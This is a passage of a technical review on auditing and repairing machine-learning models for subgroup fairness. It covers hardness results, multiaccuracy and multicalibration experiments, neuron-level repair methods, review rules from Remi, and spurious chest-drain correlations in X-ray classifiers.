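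Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that auditing can be hard even when the subgroups are large and the data has a simple distribution. In their setting, the attributes are independent and normally distributed, and a subgroup is everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above zero, so every subgroup contains exactly half the population. Earlier work had proved a similar result when the cut-off could be any number, but left open whether fixing it at zero would make the search easier.

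The proof relies on Learning With Errors, the cryptography problem of telling whether numbers come from a hidden linear formula with added noise or are purely random. Most researchers believe it is very hard. If they are right, no auditor that runs in polynomial time is guaranteed to find a subgroup whose violation is at least 1/d of the largest, where d is the number of attributes. The same is true for 1/d² and any higher power.

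This result concerns the worst case as d grows, so it doesn't rule out a reliable audit of three or four attributes. But if a fast auditor searches many attributes and finds nothing, that doesn't prove the model is fair.

### The test on four datasets

Kearns and colleagues tested FairFictPlay on four datasets. They varied the limit from 0 to 0.03, recorded each model's error and largest detected violation, and kept the models that no other model beat on both. These models form a curve that shows how much error rises with each reduction in unfairness.

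| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Cheap reductions at first, then costly ones |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Roughly constant cost |
| Census Income | 2,021 | 3 | Uneven, with cheap and costly stretches |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Uneven, but zero violation for about 2 points of error |

On Communities and Crime, the largest violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup whose truly negative members are 10% of all communities, this means the gap fell from 26 points to less than 5. The model misclassified about 80 more communities. Removing the violation completely raised the error to about 21%. A model that always predicts low crime has an error of 30%, so perfect fairness by this measure eliminated about half of the trained model's advantage over it.

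The experiments also included an algorithm that equalises false positive rates for each attribute separately. It left much larger subgroup violations than FairFictPlay on three of the datasets. On Student, its violation never fell below 0.002, even after the error had risen by more than 3 points. On Law School, however, it did almost as well as FairFictPlay, so a developer would have gained little by searching combinations of attributes.

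To check whether the auditor was missing violations, Kearns and colleagues reran the Communities and Crime experiment with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and calculated the violation for 400 subgroups directly. The largest was 0.028 at the start and less than 0.0028 after about 1,300 rounds. Mostly white communities had too many false positives at first, mostly Black ones did by round 7, and mostly white ones did again by round 13. A developer who made one correction and didn't re-audit could easily have ended up with the opposite bias. The results are reassuring for two attributes, but the auditor may not work as well with all 18.

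The experiments used only linear classifiers, so they don't show that the game works for neural networks. Training a new linear classifier in each round took little compute, but most runs on Communities and Crime needed 6,000 to 8,000 rounds to settle, and on Census Income the results were still fluctuating after about 180,000. Few developers have the compute to retrain a large network that many times.

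Kearns and colleagues also measured error and fairness on the same records they used for training and auditing. With 396 students or 18 attributes, some of the improvement could come from fitting chance patterns that wouldn't recur in new data. Because they report violations without each subgroup's false positive rate, it's also unclear how much of the improvement came from raising the rate for subgroups where it had been lower.

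### Multiaccuracy

Repeated auditing takes much less computation if the developer corrects the network's outputs instead of retraining it. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) does this using only the network's predictions and a fairly small set of labelled examples, so even a client who buys predictions from another company could use the method.

A model is multiaccurate if its predictions are right on average in every subgroup that the auditor can identify. If f(x) is the predicted probability, y is the true outcome (1 or 0) and c(x) is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the condition is

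| average of c(x) × (f(x) − y) | ≤ α

Suppose a subgroup is 20% of the population, and the model gives its members an average probability of 30%, but 45% of them have the outcome. The left side is 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03. A small group can have a large error and still pass, as in the game.

The auditor is a simple regression model that tries to predict the network's errors, f(x) − y, from features of the input. If it succeeds by more than α, the method lowers the network's predictions where the auditor predicts they are too high and raises them where it predicts they are too low. The auditor then searches for a pattern in the remaining errors. It searches all the inputs together, and also searches those the network labelled positive and those it labelled negative separately. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains that the program saves each correction in a list and applies the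 corrections in order to every prediction for a new person.

Unlike a penalty for unequal rates, these corrections aim to bring predictions closer to the truth, so they needn't make anyone's predictions worse. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee for any subgroup the auditor checks:

error after correction ≤ 3 × (error before) + 4β

Here β is a tolerance that depends on α and the subgroup's size. The guarantee is loose. With β at 1%, it allows a subgroup's error to rise from 5% to 19%, though Kim and colleagues consider such results very unlikely.

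They tested the method on a network trained to classify the sex of faces in CelebA, where it was 98.4% accurate. For the audit they used 855 photographs from the *Gender Shades* collection, which is balanced by sex and skin type, and they kept another 415 for testing. The auditor didn't see anyone's sex or race. As a comparison, they retrained the network's last two layers on the audit photographs. The table gives error rates:

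| Group | Original network | Multiaccuracy correction | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Women | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Dark-skinned people | 18.8% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Light-skinned people | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The correction removed more than two-thirds of the errors on dark-skinned women after only five rounds. Kim and colleagues call its performance comparable to retraining, but retraining was better for every group in the table. The overall difference is about seven photographs out of 415, so some of it may be chance. The retraining used all the audit photographs without singling out any subgroup, which suggests that balanced data alone can remove many of the errors.

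The auditor was also useful for diagnosis. The photographs it scored highest were all of women in the first round and mainly of dark-skinned women in the second. A developer could use this ranking to decide what kinds of photographs to collect, even without labels for race or sex.

In the other two experiments, the networks used tabular data. On census records, the correction reduced the overall error in predicting income from 19.3% to 14.7%. The error fell most for White men, from 24.9% to 18.3%, and barely changed for Black women, from 4.8% to 4.5%. The method focuses on groups with high error rates, which may not be the disadvantaged groups. The other experiment used real health records with invented diseases, and the error for older women fell from 36.8% to 26.5%. No group that Kim and colleagues list did worse in either experiment. But they didn't retrain the original network on the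 audit data for these experiments, so the gains may partly come from having more data.

### Multicalibration and when it helps

A network can satisfy multiaccuracy on a subgroup and still predict poorly for individuals in it. Suppose the network predicts a 20% risk of disease for half of a subgroup and an 80% risk for the other half, when the true risk is 50% for both. The average prediction is correct, so an auditor that checks only the subgroup as a whole finds nothing wrong.

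Multicalibration is stricter. A model is calibrated if 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk have the outcome, and likewise for every other predicted risk. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each subgroup on a list, even when subgroups overlap. The original algorithm, from 2018, sorts predictions into ranges, compares them with the outcomes in each subgroup, and shifts the predictions where the two differ too much. A shift for women can disturb the calibration for older people, so the algorithm has to check every subgroup again.

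Each shift reduces the squared error on the data used for the correction. If a network predicts a 20% disease risk for each of 100 people and 40 of them have the disease, the average squared error is 0.28, and raising the prediction to 40% reduces it to 0.24. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that multicalibration therefore doesn't have to increase a model's loss, although the corrections make the model more complex. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that a developer can then adjust the corrected predictions to meet other fairness constraints, even when the groups overlap.

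But a network may not need the correction. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. They named 10 to 20 groups for each dataset in advance, so they tested correction without discovery. Their main measure was the calibration error in the worst group, which is roughly the average distance between predicted probabilities and actual rates. They also tried isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts all predictions with a single rising curve and ignores groups. Three of their results show how much the outcome varied:

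| Network and data | Ordinary training | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, health survey (MEPS) | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| DistilBERT, online comments (CivilComments) | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews (Amazon Polarity) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, multicalibration rarely helped neural networks. The gains were at most 0.01 on three of the five datasets. On the health survey, it produced no significant gain and reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. The exception was HMDA, a dataset of mortgage records, where the worst group's error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. On images and text, the original algorithm helped in five of six cases. The largest gain was on images of tissue, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six and did best on CivilComments, although it had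 no information about groups.

One likely reason for the small gains is that ordinary training also minimises loss. If a simple correction for a subgroup would reduce the loss, a large enough network has probably already learned it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops a theory of this, but Hansen and colleagues caution that the proof assumes an idealised form of training.

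The correction also needs data that the network hasn't trained on. Networks fit their training examples so closely that an audit of the same examples may find little to correct. On one credit dataset, reusing the training data raised the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. But holding data back leaves less for training. On the mortgage records, Hansen and colleagues got the best calibration for the worst group by holding back 40% of the training data, but accuracy was about 2 points lower than when they held back 10%, which gave the best accuracy.

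The algorithms are also sensitive to their settings. Trying all the settings for one model took one to two hours with 100,000 examples, and many of the settings produced no improvement. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a method such as isotonic regression and checking whether the worst group's error is low enough. The check is needed because a simple method can also increase the error. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports a test on a tree-based model and US census data in which isotonic regression reduced the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the predictions, raised it to 0.406.

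Recent work tries to make multicalibration more practical. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the way the usual algorithms round predictions to a limited set of values at every step. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) avoids this rounding by fitting a collection of decision trees. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) addresses data with incomplete or imprecise labels, which are common when auditors don't know everyone's true outcome.

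## Repairing neurons or blocking inputs instead of retraining

A company that buys a network often can't retrain it, because the seller keeps the training data private. The company may still be able to change a few of the network's parameters, or have people decide the cases where the network is unreliable. An audit can guide either approach. Changing parameters requires labelled examples from the group that the network treats badly, and sending cases to people requires a rule that describes those cases.

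### How FairFLRep chooses which parameters to change

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts a debugging technique from software engineering. It looks for the parameters that seem most responsible for a bias and changes only those, usually considering just the final layer to keep the search small. It needs a repair set of labelled examples that the network didn't see in training, with each person's group recorded. It compares only two groups at a time, so a developer who wanted to correct a discovered subgroup would have to compare it with everyone else.

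FairFLRep calculates two numbers for each parameter. The gradient is how much the loss changes when the parameter changes slightly, and the forward impact is how much the parameter contributes to the output. If the network classifies sex and is less accurate on women, FairFLRep calculates both numbers separately for the women and men it got wrong and for those it got right. It then gives the parameter a score for each number:

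score = R_wrong × g(women, wrong) / (1 + g(men, wrong)) − R_right × g(women, right) / (1 + g(men, right))

Here g is either the gradient or the forward impact. The multiplier R_wrong simplifies to women's error rate divided by men's, and R_right to men's accuracy divided by women's. In an example with ten people, the network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, so R_wrong is 60/20, or 3, and R_right is 80/40, or 2. Suppose a parameter has a g of 0.6 for misclassified women, 0.2 for misclassified men and 0.1 for each of the other two sets. Its score is 3 × 0.6/1.2 − 2 × 0.1/1.1, or about 1.32. If the 0.6 and 0.2 were swapped, the score would be only 0.19. FairFLRep selects every parameter that no other parameter beats on both the gradient score and the forward-impact score.

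It then uses particle swarm optimisation to look for the values that give the smallest gap on the repair set, by whichever fairness measure the developer has chosen. The search starts with 100 sets of candidate values. In each round, every set moves towards the best values it has reached so far and the best that any set has reached. The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if ten rounds pass without improvement. The target doesn't include accuracy, even though a network that gave everyone the same label would have no gap in selection rates or error rates. The main protection for accuracy is probably that the search can change so few parameters.

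### What the repairs achieved

Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on four collections of face photographs and four tabular datasets, running each experiment 30 times. They compared it with Arachne, an older repair method that tries to correct mistakes in general. In one set of 32 comparisons, the networks classified faces by sex, which was also the protected attribute. FairFLRep had the smaller fairness gap in 29 of them, but it was less accurate than Arachne in 19 and more accurate in 10.

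FairFLRep's step for locating biased parameters seems to add little. Openja and colleagues ran a version that chose the parameters with Arachne's method but still searched for a smaller fairness gap. FairFLRep did significantly better on fairness than this version in seven of the 32 comparisons, with no meaningful difference in 23. Most of the improvement over Arachne therefore came from making fairness the target of the search.

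It isn't clear what these 32 comparisons measured. If a network classifies sex perfectly, it predicts "male" for every man and no women, which is the largest possible violation of demographic parity. The tests presumably measured something closer to equal accuracy, but that isn't in the published formulas. The experiments in which the network predicted something other than the protected attribute are easier to interpret. On the tabular datasets, FairFLRep had the smallest gaps by most measures and brought the two groups' accuracy closer together without a large overall loss.

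A developer still has to choose the fairness measure carefully. On the face datasets, repairing the gap in false positive rates often left a larger gap in selection rates than repairing that gap itself. Changing an earlier layer instead of the last one was usually no better. The exceptions were mainly two tabular datasets with 28 and 40 attributes, where bias may be spread through more of the network.

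### FairNeuron's selective retraining

*FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) also looks for the parts of a network that cause bias, but corrects them by retraining on selected examples. It traces chains of units where training for accuracy conflicts with training for fairness, then finds the training examples that activate these chains. When the network trains on one of those examples, FairNeuron switches off units outside the chains. The remaining units then have to learn from all the features instead of relying mainly on the protected attribute. The network trains on the other examples as usual.

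Gao and colleagues report that FairNeuron shrank the demographic parity gap by 57.65% on average across three public datasets. Training took about a fifth as long as with Ethical Adversaries, a method that trains a second model to detect unfairness. FairNeuron doesn't need a second model, although Openja and colleagues say it does. It does need the original training data, so it wouldn't help a company that had bought only the network. It also groups people by how the network processes their records, and these groups may not match any subgroup an auditor could name.

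### Retraining on individual discriminatory cases

Other methods look for unfairness to individuals. An individual discriminatory case is an input whose prediction flips when only a protected attribute changes, such as a loan application that the network rejects from a woman but would approve from an otherwise identical man. Several tools generate such cases and add them to the training data, much as TestSGD adds generated members of a subgroup. ExpGA uses explanations of the network's decisions to guide a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising inputs. LIMI uses a model that generates realistic records. LIMI estimates where the network's decision changes from yes to no and tests records near that boundary, where a prediction is most likely to flip.

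Openja and colleagues compared FairFLRep with LIMI. They added cases generated by LIMI, equal to 30% of the training data, and retrained each network. On a dataset of Portuguese school pupils, LIMI found no discriminatory cases, so they had nothing to add. On the other three tabular datasets, retraining tended to raise overall accuracy, but the accuracy gaps between men and women, or between Black and white people, often remained or widened.

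A network can have a large gap between groups without any discriminatory cases. Suppose a lender's network ignores sex and approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, which 60% of men and 40% of women meet. Changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, so a search for flipped predictions finds nothing to correct, yet the gap in approval rates is 20 points. There can also be discriminatory cases with almost no gap, as in the program Galhotra and colleagues tested, where flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

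Retraining can also leave more discriminatory cases than before. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, tested two quick ways to fine-tune a network. The first trains it on copies of records with the protected attribute flipped and the true label unchanged. The second, GRFT, takes pairs of inputs with conflicting predictions and brings the network's outputs for them closer together. These are the results for a network trained on German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute:

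| Check | Original network | Trained on flipped copies | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory cases among real applicants | 2.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Discriminatory cases among random inputs | 7.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Cases found by ADF, a search tool (original = 1) | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Cases found by NeuronFair, a search tool (original = 1) | 1.00 | 5.79 | 0.05 |

Training on flipped copies reduced discrimination among random inputs, but among the 1,000 real applicants it increased the number of discriminatory cases from 26 to 43. GRFT did well on three of the checks, but ADF found 20% more discriminatory cases after GRFT than in the original network. A re-audit that used only one of these checks could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

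### What provable repair guarantees

Ma and colleagues developed a repair method, ProF, that can rule out discriminatory cases for specific people. For each person x in a repair set, they define S(x) as all the versions of that person's record with different values of the protected attribute. The network predicts "yes" if its output f is zero or more and "no" otherwise. ProF guarantees that, for every x in the repair set,

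either the lowest value of f over S(x) ≥ 0, or the highest value of f over S(x) < 0

In other words, every version of the record gets the same prediction. A looser definition of S(x) also includes records that differ slightly in one other attribute, such as by an hour in weekly working time.

The proof requires a range that is certain to contain the network's output for every record in S(x). ProF starts with the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer. Calculating each unit's range separately can make the final range much too wide. In one small example, this gives outputs from −1.8 to 1, but the true minimum is −0.6. An output of −1.8 would require two units to reach their highest values at the same time, which no input can cause. ProF therefore tracks how the units' values depend on the inputs, which gives a narrower range.

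ProF repairs the network in two stages. It first adjusts all the layers except the last so that different versions of a person produce similar features. This stage is a short round of retraining, but it uses only a small part of the original data, up to 500 ordinary training examples, to preserve accuracy. ProF then finds the smallest change to the final layer that meets the condition above for everyone in the repair set.

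The guarantee covers 100 people whom Ma and colleagues picked at random from the training data, and most of them were not discriminatory cases before the repair. The bank-marketing network had only one discriminatory case among its 100, and the highest count was 42, for age on COMPAS. A developer could make the guarantee more useful by filling the repair set with cases from an audit instead.

For everyone else, the evidence comes from tests rather than proof. Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, ProF reduced the average share of discriminatory cases in the full dataset from 10.56% to 0.43%, while GRFT reduced it to 3.02%. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points with ProF and 3.3 with GRFT. The two methods differed most in accuracy for age on COMPAS, where it fell from 73.9% to 70.3% with ProF and to 63.2% with GRFT.

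ProF proves that predictions are consistent, but not that they are correct or that groups have equal results. A network that rejected everyone would pass, and so would the lender's network with its 20-point gap. Under the stricter definition of S(x), a developer could get the same guarantee for every possible person by cutting the protected attribute's connections to the rest of the network. Ma and colleagues don't compare ProF with this simpler repair, so it's hard to say how much accuracy their method preserves. Cutting the connections wouldn't be enough under the looser definition, because small changes in other attributes could still change a prediction.

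### How Remi sends cases to human review

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, which leaves the model unchanged and withholds some of its decisions. Remi is designed to find regions where a protected attribute affects the outcome. It creates a counterpart for each person by changing the protected attribute and any other attribute that depends on it. It labels the pair fair if both get the same decision and unfair otherwise. It then trains a decision tree to predict these labels and turns the "unfair" branches into rules. If a new case fits one of the rules, the system can send it to a person for review.

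One test uses a small program that hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better (lower numbers are better), and anyone whose years of experience exceed their college rank minus 5. Ethnicity isn't in this formula, but in the simulated population one ethnic group's college ranks are five places worse. An applicant with 12 years of experience and a college rank of 16 is hired, because 12 is more than 11. With the other ethnicity, the same applicant would have a rank of 21 and be rejected, because 12 is less than 16. This wouldn't count as unfair under ProF's stricter definition, because changing ethnicity alone never changes the decision.

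Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi found 2,250 whose outcome depended on ethnicity in this way. One of its rules, which accounts for 301 of these cases, covers applicants with a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25 and between 11.99 and 14.84 years of experience, whose rank would be between 17.85 and 22.95 if their ethnicity were different. Remi needed 97 rules to cover 98% of the 2,250 cases, even though the pattern is simple. Except at top-ranked colleges, ethnicity changes the outcome when an applicant's college rank, before the five-place penalty, equals their years of experience or is less than five above it. A decision tree compares one attribute at a time with a fixed number, so it has to approximate this diagonal band with many small boxes.

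The rules reduced the number of discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to two. Akash and colleagues also tried replacing the program with a new decision tree trained on the decisions for people's counterparts, but this increased the number to 2,430.

They then tested Remi on 20 neural networks, 12 trained on census records and eight on bank-marketing data. They ran tools including ExpGA and Themis for an hour to find discriminatory cases, then learned the rules from them. The rules cut discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%, more than retraining methods such as ExpGA's. This comparison favours Remi, though, because a withheld decision can't count as discriminatory, while a retrained network has to decide every case. A fairer test would let the retrained network withhold the same number of decisions.

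The number of harmless cases that the rules block depends on how clear the pattern is. In the hiring program, about 99% of the cases that a decision tree flagged were discriminatory, so only about one harmless case in 1,000 would go to review. The results were much worse for a program that assesses defendants partly at random, with age as the protected attribute. The tree found 53% of the discriminatory cases, and 64% of those it flagged were discriminatory. For 6,908 defendants, these figures imply that rules from the tree would send about 2,700 to review, including some 970 whose decision didn't depend on age, or about 27% of the harmless cases. Nearly half of the discriminatory cases would still get an automatic decision. Some of those may not be age discrimination, since a program that decides partly at random can treat two identical people differently.

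Human review also moves the decision to people who may have their own biases, and it can create a new difference in treatment. If changing someone's ethnicity also changes their college rank, one version of the person may fit a rule while the other doesn't, so one gets a human reviewer and the other an automatic rejection.

### Compute, access and accuracy

The times in this table come from different networks and computers, so they show only the rough scale of the work.

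| Method | Reported time | Access to parameters? | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFLRep | 50 seconds to 7 minutes | Yes | Below Arachne's in 19 of 32 face comparisons |
| FairNeuron | A fifth of Ethical Adversaries' training time | Yes | Roughly stable |
| ProF | 18 seconds on average | Yes | Down 2.3 points on average |
| Retraining with LIMI's cases | 43 seconds to 16 minutes | Only for retraining | Often up overall, with wider gaps between groups |
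| Remi | One hour to search each neural network | No | Network unchanged, but it decides fewer cases |

Repair isn't always faster than retraining. On COMPAS, FairFLRep took about two minutes, while generating LIMI's cases and retraining took 43 seconds. On health-survey data with race as the protected attribute, FairFLRep took under three minutes and LIMI took nearly 16 minutes. These tabular networks are small. Repair would probably save the most time on the larger face networks, but Openja and colleagues don't report how long fully retraining those would take.

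A client with access only to a network's predictions could use Remi or corrections based on multicalibration, but none of the other methods in the table. Those methods change the network itself, which can then make decisions without anyone's protected attributes, unless it already took them as inputs. Remi's rules may need these attributes. The hiring rule above refers to the rank an applicant would have with a different ethnicity, so the system needs the applicant's ethnicity to apply it. Rules that use only a person's actual record, without protected attributes, avoid this, and Akash and colleagues found that trees trained on the original records alone located discriminatory cases about as well.

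The type of data can also limit which methods are possible. ProF, LIMI and Remi all rely on changing a protected attribute in a table, so they don't work on photographs. FairFLRep works on photographs because it needs only a group label for each example in the repair set.

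## When the worst-served subgroup is the wrong one to train on

Audit-guided retraining usually corrects for the subgroup where the audit found the disparity. This can fail if the errors come from something else that is more common in one group. Researchers ran into this problem when investigating a gap between men and women on chest X-rays.

### Chest drains and the gap between the sexes

The gap appears in networks that look for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested two obvious explanations for it on two public X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it.

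Researchers tested two explanations for why networks that read chest X-rays perform differently on men and women. The first was that the training data had too few women, so they trained networks on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. On the NIH dataset, the networks did better on men even when every training image showed a woman. On CheXpert, they did better on women. The second explanation was that breast tissue hides part of the lungs. Cropping out the bottom two-fifths of every image removed the breasts but didn't close the gap. A biological cause should also have favoured the same sex in both datasets.

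Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, then looked for a cause with slice discovery. They clustered the images by the network's own features and compared the clusters it handled best and worst. This led them to chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat pneumothorax. The network gave higher scores to images with a drain whether or not the patient had the disease, and did so for both sexes. (One sentence in their results says that the badly classified patients without pneumothorax had fewer drains than average. That is the opposite of what this explanation predicts, and is probably a slip.)

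Drains were also more common in men in two of the three sets of images with labels for them:

| Images | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures could explain why the gap reverses. On NIH, a network that relies on drains finds a larger share of cases in men than in women. On CheXpert, it finds about the same share in each sex but raises more false alarms on men.

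Olesen and colleagues checked this on CheXpert by equalising the share of test images with drains between men and women. The gap between the sexes was significant before this change but not afterwards, so drains probably explain much of it. However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap vanished, especially as only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels. The well-classified and badly classified clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases.

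The evidence is weaker for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Olesen and colleagues suspected the wires of heart monitors (ECG) and labelled 100 images by hand from each of four clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the images from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. This pattern would fit a network that treats wires as a sign of the disease. But Olesen and colleagues aren't radiologists, and they didn't test whether balancing how often wires appear would close the gap between the sexes.

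An audit by sex would report either gap correctly. But if a developer responded by adding more X-rays of women, chest drains would still predict pneumothorax in the training data, so the network could still learn to rely on them.

### Changing only the groups

Alloula and colleagues tested this kind of case in controlled experiments, presented in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They built a spurious correlation into the training data of four image and text datasets. They then applied four correction methods, including group DRO and resampling, and varied the groups given to each method. The groupings ranged from coarse to fine, and some combined several attributes or contained deliberate labelling errors. They compared up to 15 groupings and trained 306 models.

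The main comparison is between grouping by the attribute that shows the disparity, such as sex, and grouping by the spurious feature together with the label, such as drain and disease. All three figures below are for the worst-served group of the attribute that shows the disparity:

| Groups used in the correction | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| Attribute that shows the disparity | 69.4% |
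| Spurious feature and label | 77.9% |

A developer who wanted to help the worse-served sex would therefore do better to ignore sex during training and group the images by drain and disease.

Grouping by the attribute with the disparity reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments, which tested four methods on four datasets. This is weak evidence of harm, because a method equally likely to help or hurt would reduce performance in at least 10 of 16 independent trials about 23% of the time. The 8.5-point difference between the two groupings is more informative. The audit had found a real disparity, but correcting for the group it identified did not help.

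### Why balancing the sexes can change nothing

Alloula and colleagues explain their results by how closely resampling makes the training data match the test data. Three binary attributes (sex, spurious feature and label) give eight kinds of example, and each makes up one-eighth of the test data.

Their figures correspond to a training set that is half male and half female, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. Suppose the feature is a chest drain, the label is disease and the stronger link is among men. The shares of the training data are then:

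| Kind of example | Original | Resampled by sex | Resampled by drain and disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, drain and disease | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.6% |
| Men, neither | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.6% |
| Men, drain only | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.0% |
| Men, disease only | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.0% |
| Women, drain and disease | 20% | 20% | 11.4% |
| Women, neither | 20% | 20% | 11.4% |
| Women, drain only | 5% | 5% | 20% |
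| Women, disease only | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| **Divergence from the target** | **0.527** | **0.527** | **0.113** |

The last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If p_i is the share of each kind of example after resampling, then

divergence = Σ (1/8) × log((1/8) / p_i)

with natural logarithms. This is the divergence of the uniform target from the resampled training data. Alloula and colleagues write the two distributions in the opposite order, but their published figures match this one. The opposite order would give 0.344 before resampling by drain and disease and 0.098 after it, so the conclusion would be the same.

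For the original data, each share appears twice in the sum, which becomes

¼ × [log(0.125/0.2375) + log(0.125/0.0125) + log(0.125/0.2) + log(0.125/0.05)] = ¼ × 2.107 = 0.527

The largest term comes from men whose drain and disease status disagree. There are ten times too few of them.

Men and women each already make up half the data, so resampling by sex leaves every example's weight unchanged. Disease and drains are also equally common in both sexes here, so grouping by sex and disease, or by sex and drain, would change nothing either.

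Grouping by drain and disease does change the weights. Examples in which the two agree make up 87.5% of the data, and resampling multiplies their share by 0.57 and the share of the others by four. A drain then no longer predicts disease across the whole training set, so the network gains much less by relying on it. The correction also reduces the share of men from 50% to 37%, so a developer who judged the result by its balance of men and women would think it had made the data worse.

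Some of the link remains within each sex, which is why the divergence doesn't reach zero. Grouping by all three attributes would remove the link completely, but images of men with only a drain or only the disease would need ten times their original weight. A dataset of 2,000 images would have only 25 of each, and the network might memorise them.

The link between drains and disease doesn't fully explain why the network performs differently for men and women. If it relied on drains equally for everyone, it would do equally badly on both sexes in a balanced test. The gap probably arises because it relies on drains more for men, which requires it to recognise sex from the image. Networks can do this easily with chest X-rays. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, those trained to identify a patient's sex reached an AUROC of at least 0.98.

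### What held up, and what the experiments assume

Noisy group labels and finer groups did little harm in Alloula and colleagues' experiments, and the drain example suggests why. If 10% of the drain labels were wrong at random, resampling by drain and disease would still reduce the divergence from 0.527 to about 0.21. Randomly splitting each group would hardly change the weights, provided the parts stayed large enough. An auditor who has found the right feature can therefore probably use cheap, imperfect labels for it.

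Finding that feature is the hard part, and the experiments don't test it. Alloula and colleagues built the spurious correlations themselves, so they knew which feature to group by. They also knew the target distribution. A hospital may not have an even mix of patients with and without drains, and if it mostly X-rays patients after treatment, drains will still be correlated with pneumothorax there. Training the model not to rely on drains could then lower its accuracy, although it might help with untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis is more useful.

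*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* proves a related result about methods that strip information about a protected attribute from a network's features. If the test data has the same distribution as the training data, such a method can't remove information the network would have used without also losing information that helps predict the label. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) warns that balancing data may fail to make a model fair or robust, and that it shouldn't be the default. Whether to balance depends on what causes what in the application.

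### When more data from a group helps that group

A group's own data can still matter. When Alloula and colleagues varied groups' shares of the training data in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025), they also tried to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share. For each attribute, they fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the estimated gain in a group's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, as its share goes from nothing to everything. These slopes are from networks in which every layer was free to change:

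| Data | Attribute | Estimated gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| Online comments | Year of comment | 1.3 |
| Online comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 |

Sex made almost no difference on chest X-rays but a clear difference on skin lesions, so a developer can't assume that balancing by sex always helps or never helps.

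Groups didn't consistently gain more when they had been rare in the earlier training data, when the network had started out worse on them, or when their positive and negative cases were unbalanced. The last two of these three common explanations fit the online comments well, but neither fit the skin lesions.

Alloula and colleagues propose that the gain depends on how differently the network represents the two groups. They compare the groups' features separately for positive and negative cases, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the distance is no more than ε, they prove that retraining the final layer on a different mix of groups changes a group's accuracy by at most

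2ε + (change in overall accuracy)

With a distance of 0.02 and an overall change of one point, no group's accuracy could move by more than five points. The result is stated for accuracy in general, but it is safe only for balanced accuracy or for groups in which the outcome is equally common. Otherwise, a network that always predicts disease and one that never does could have the same overall accuracy but very different accuracy on a group in which most people are ill.

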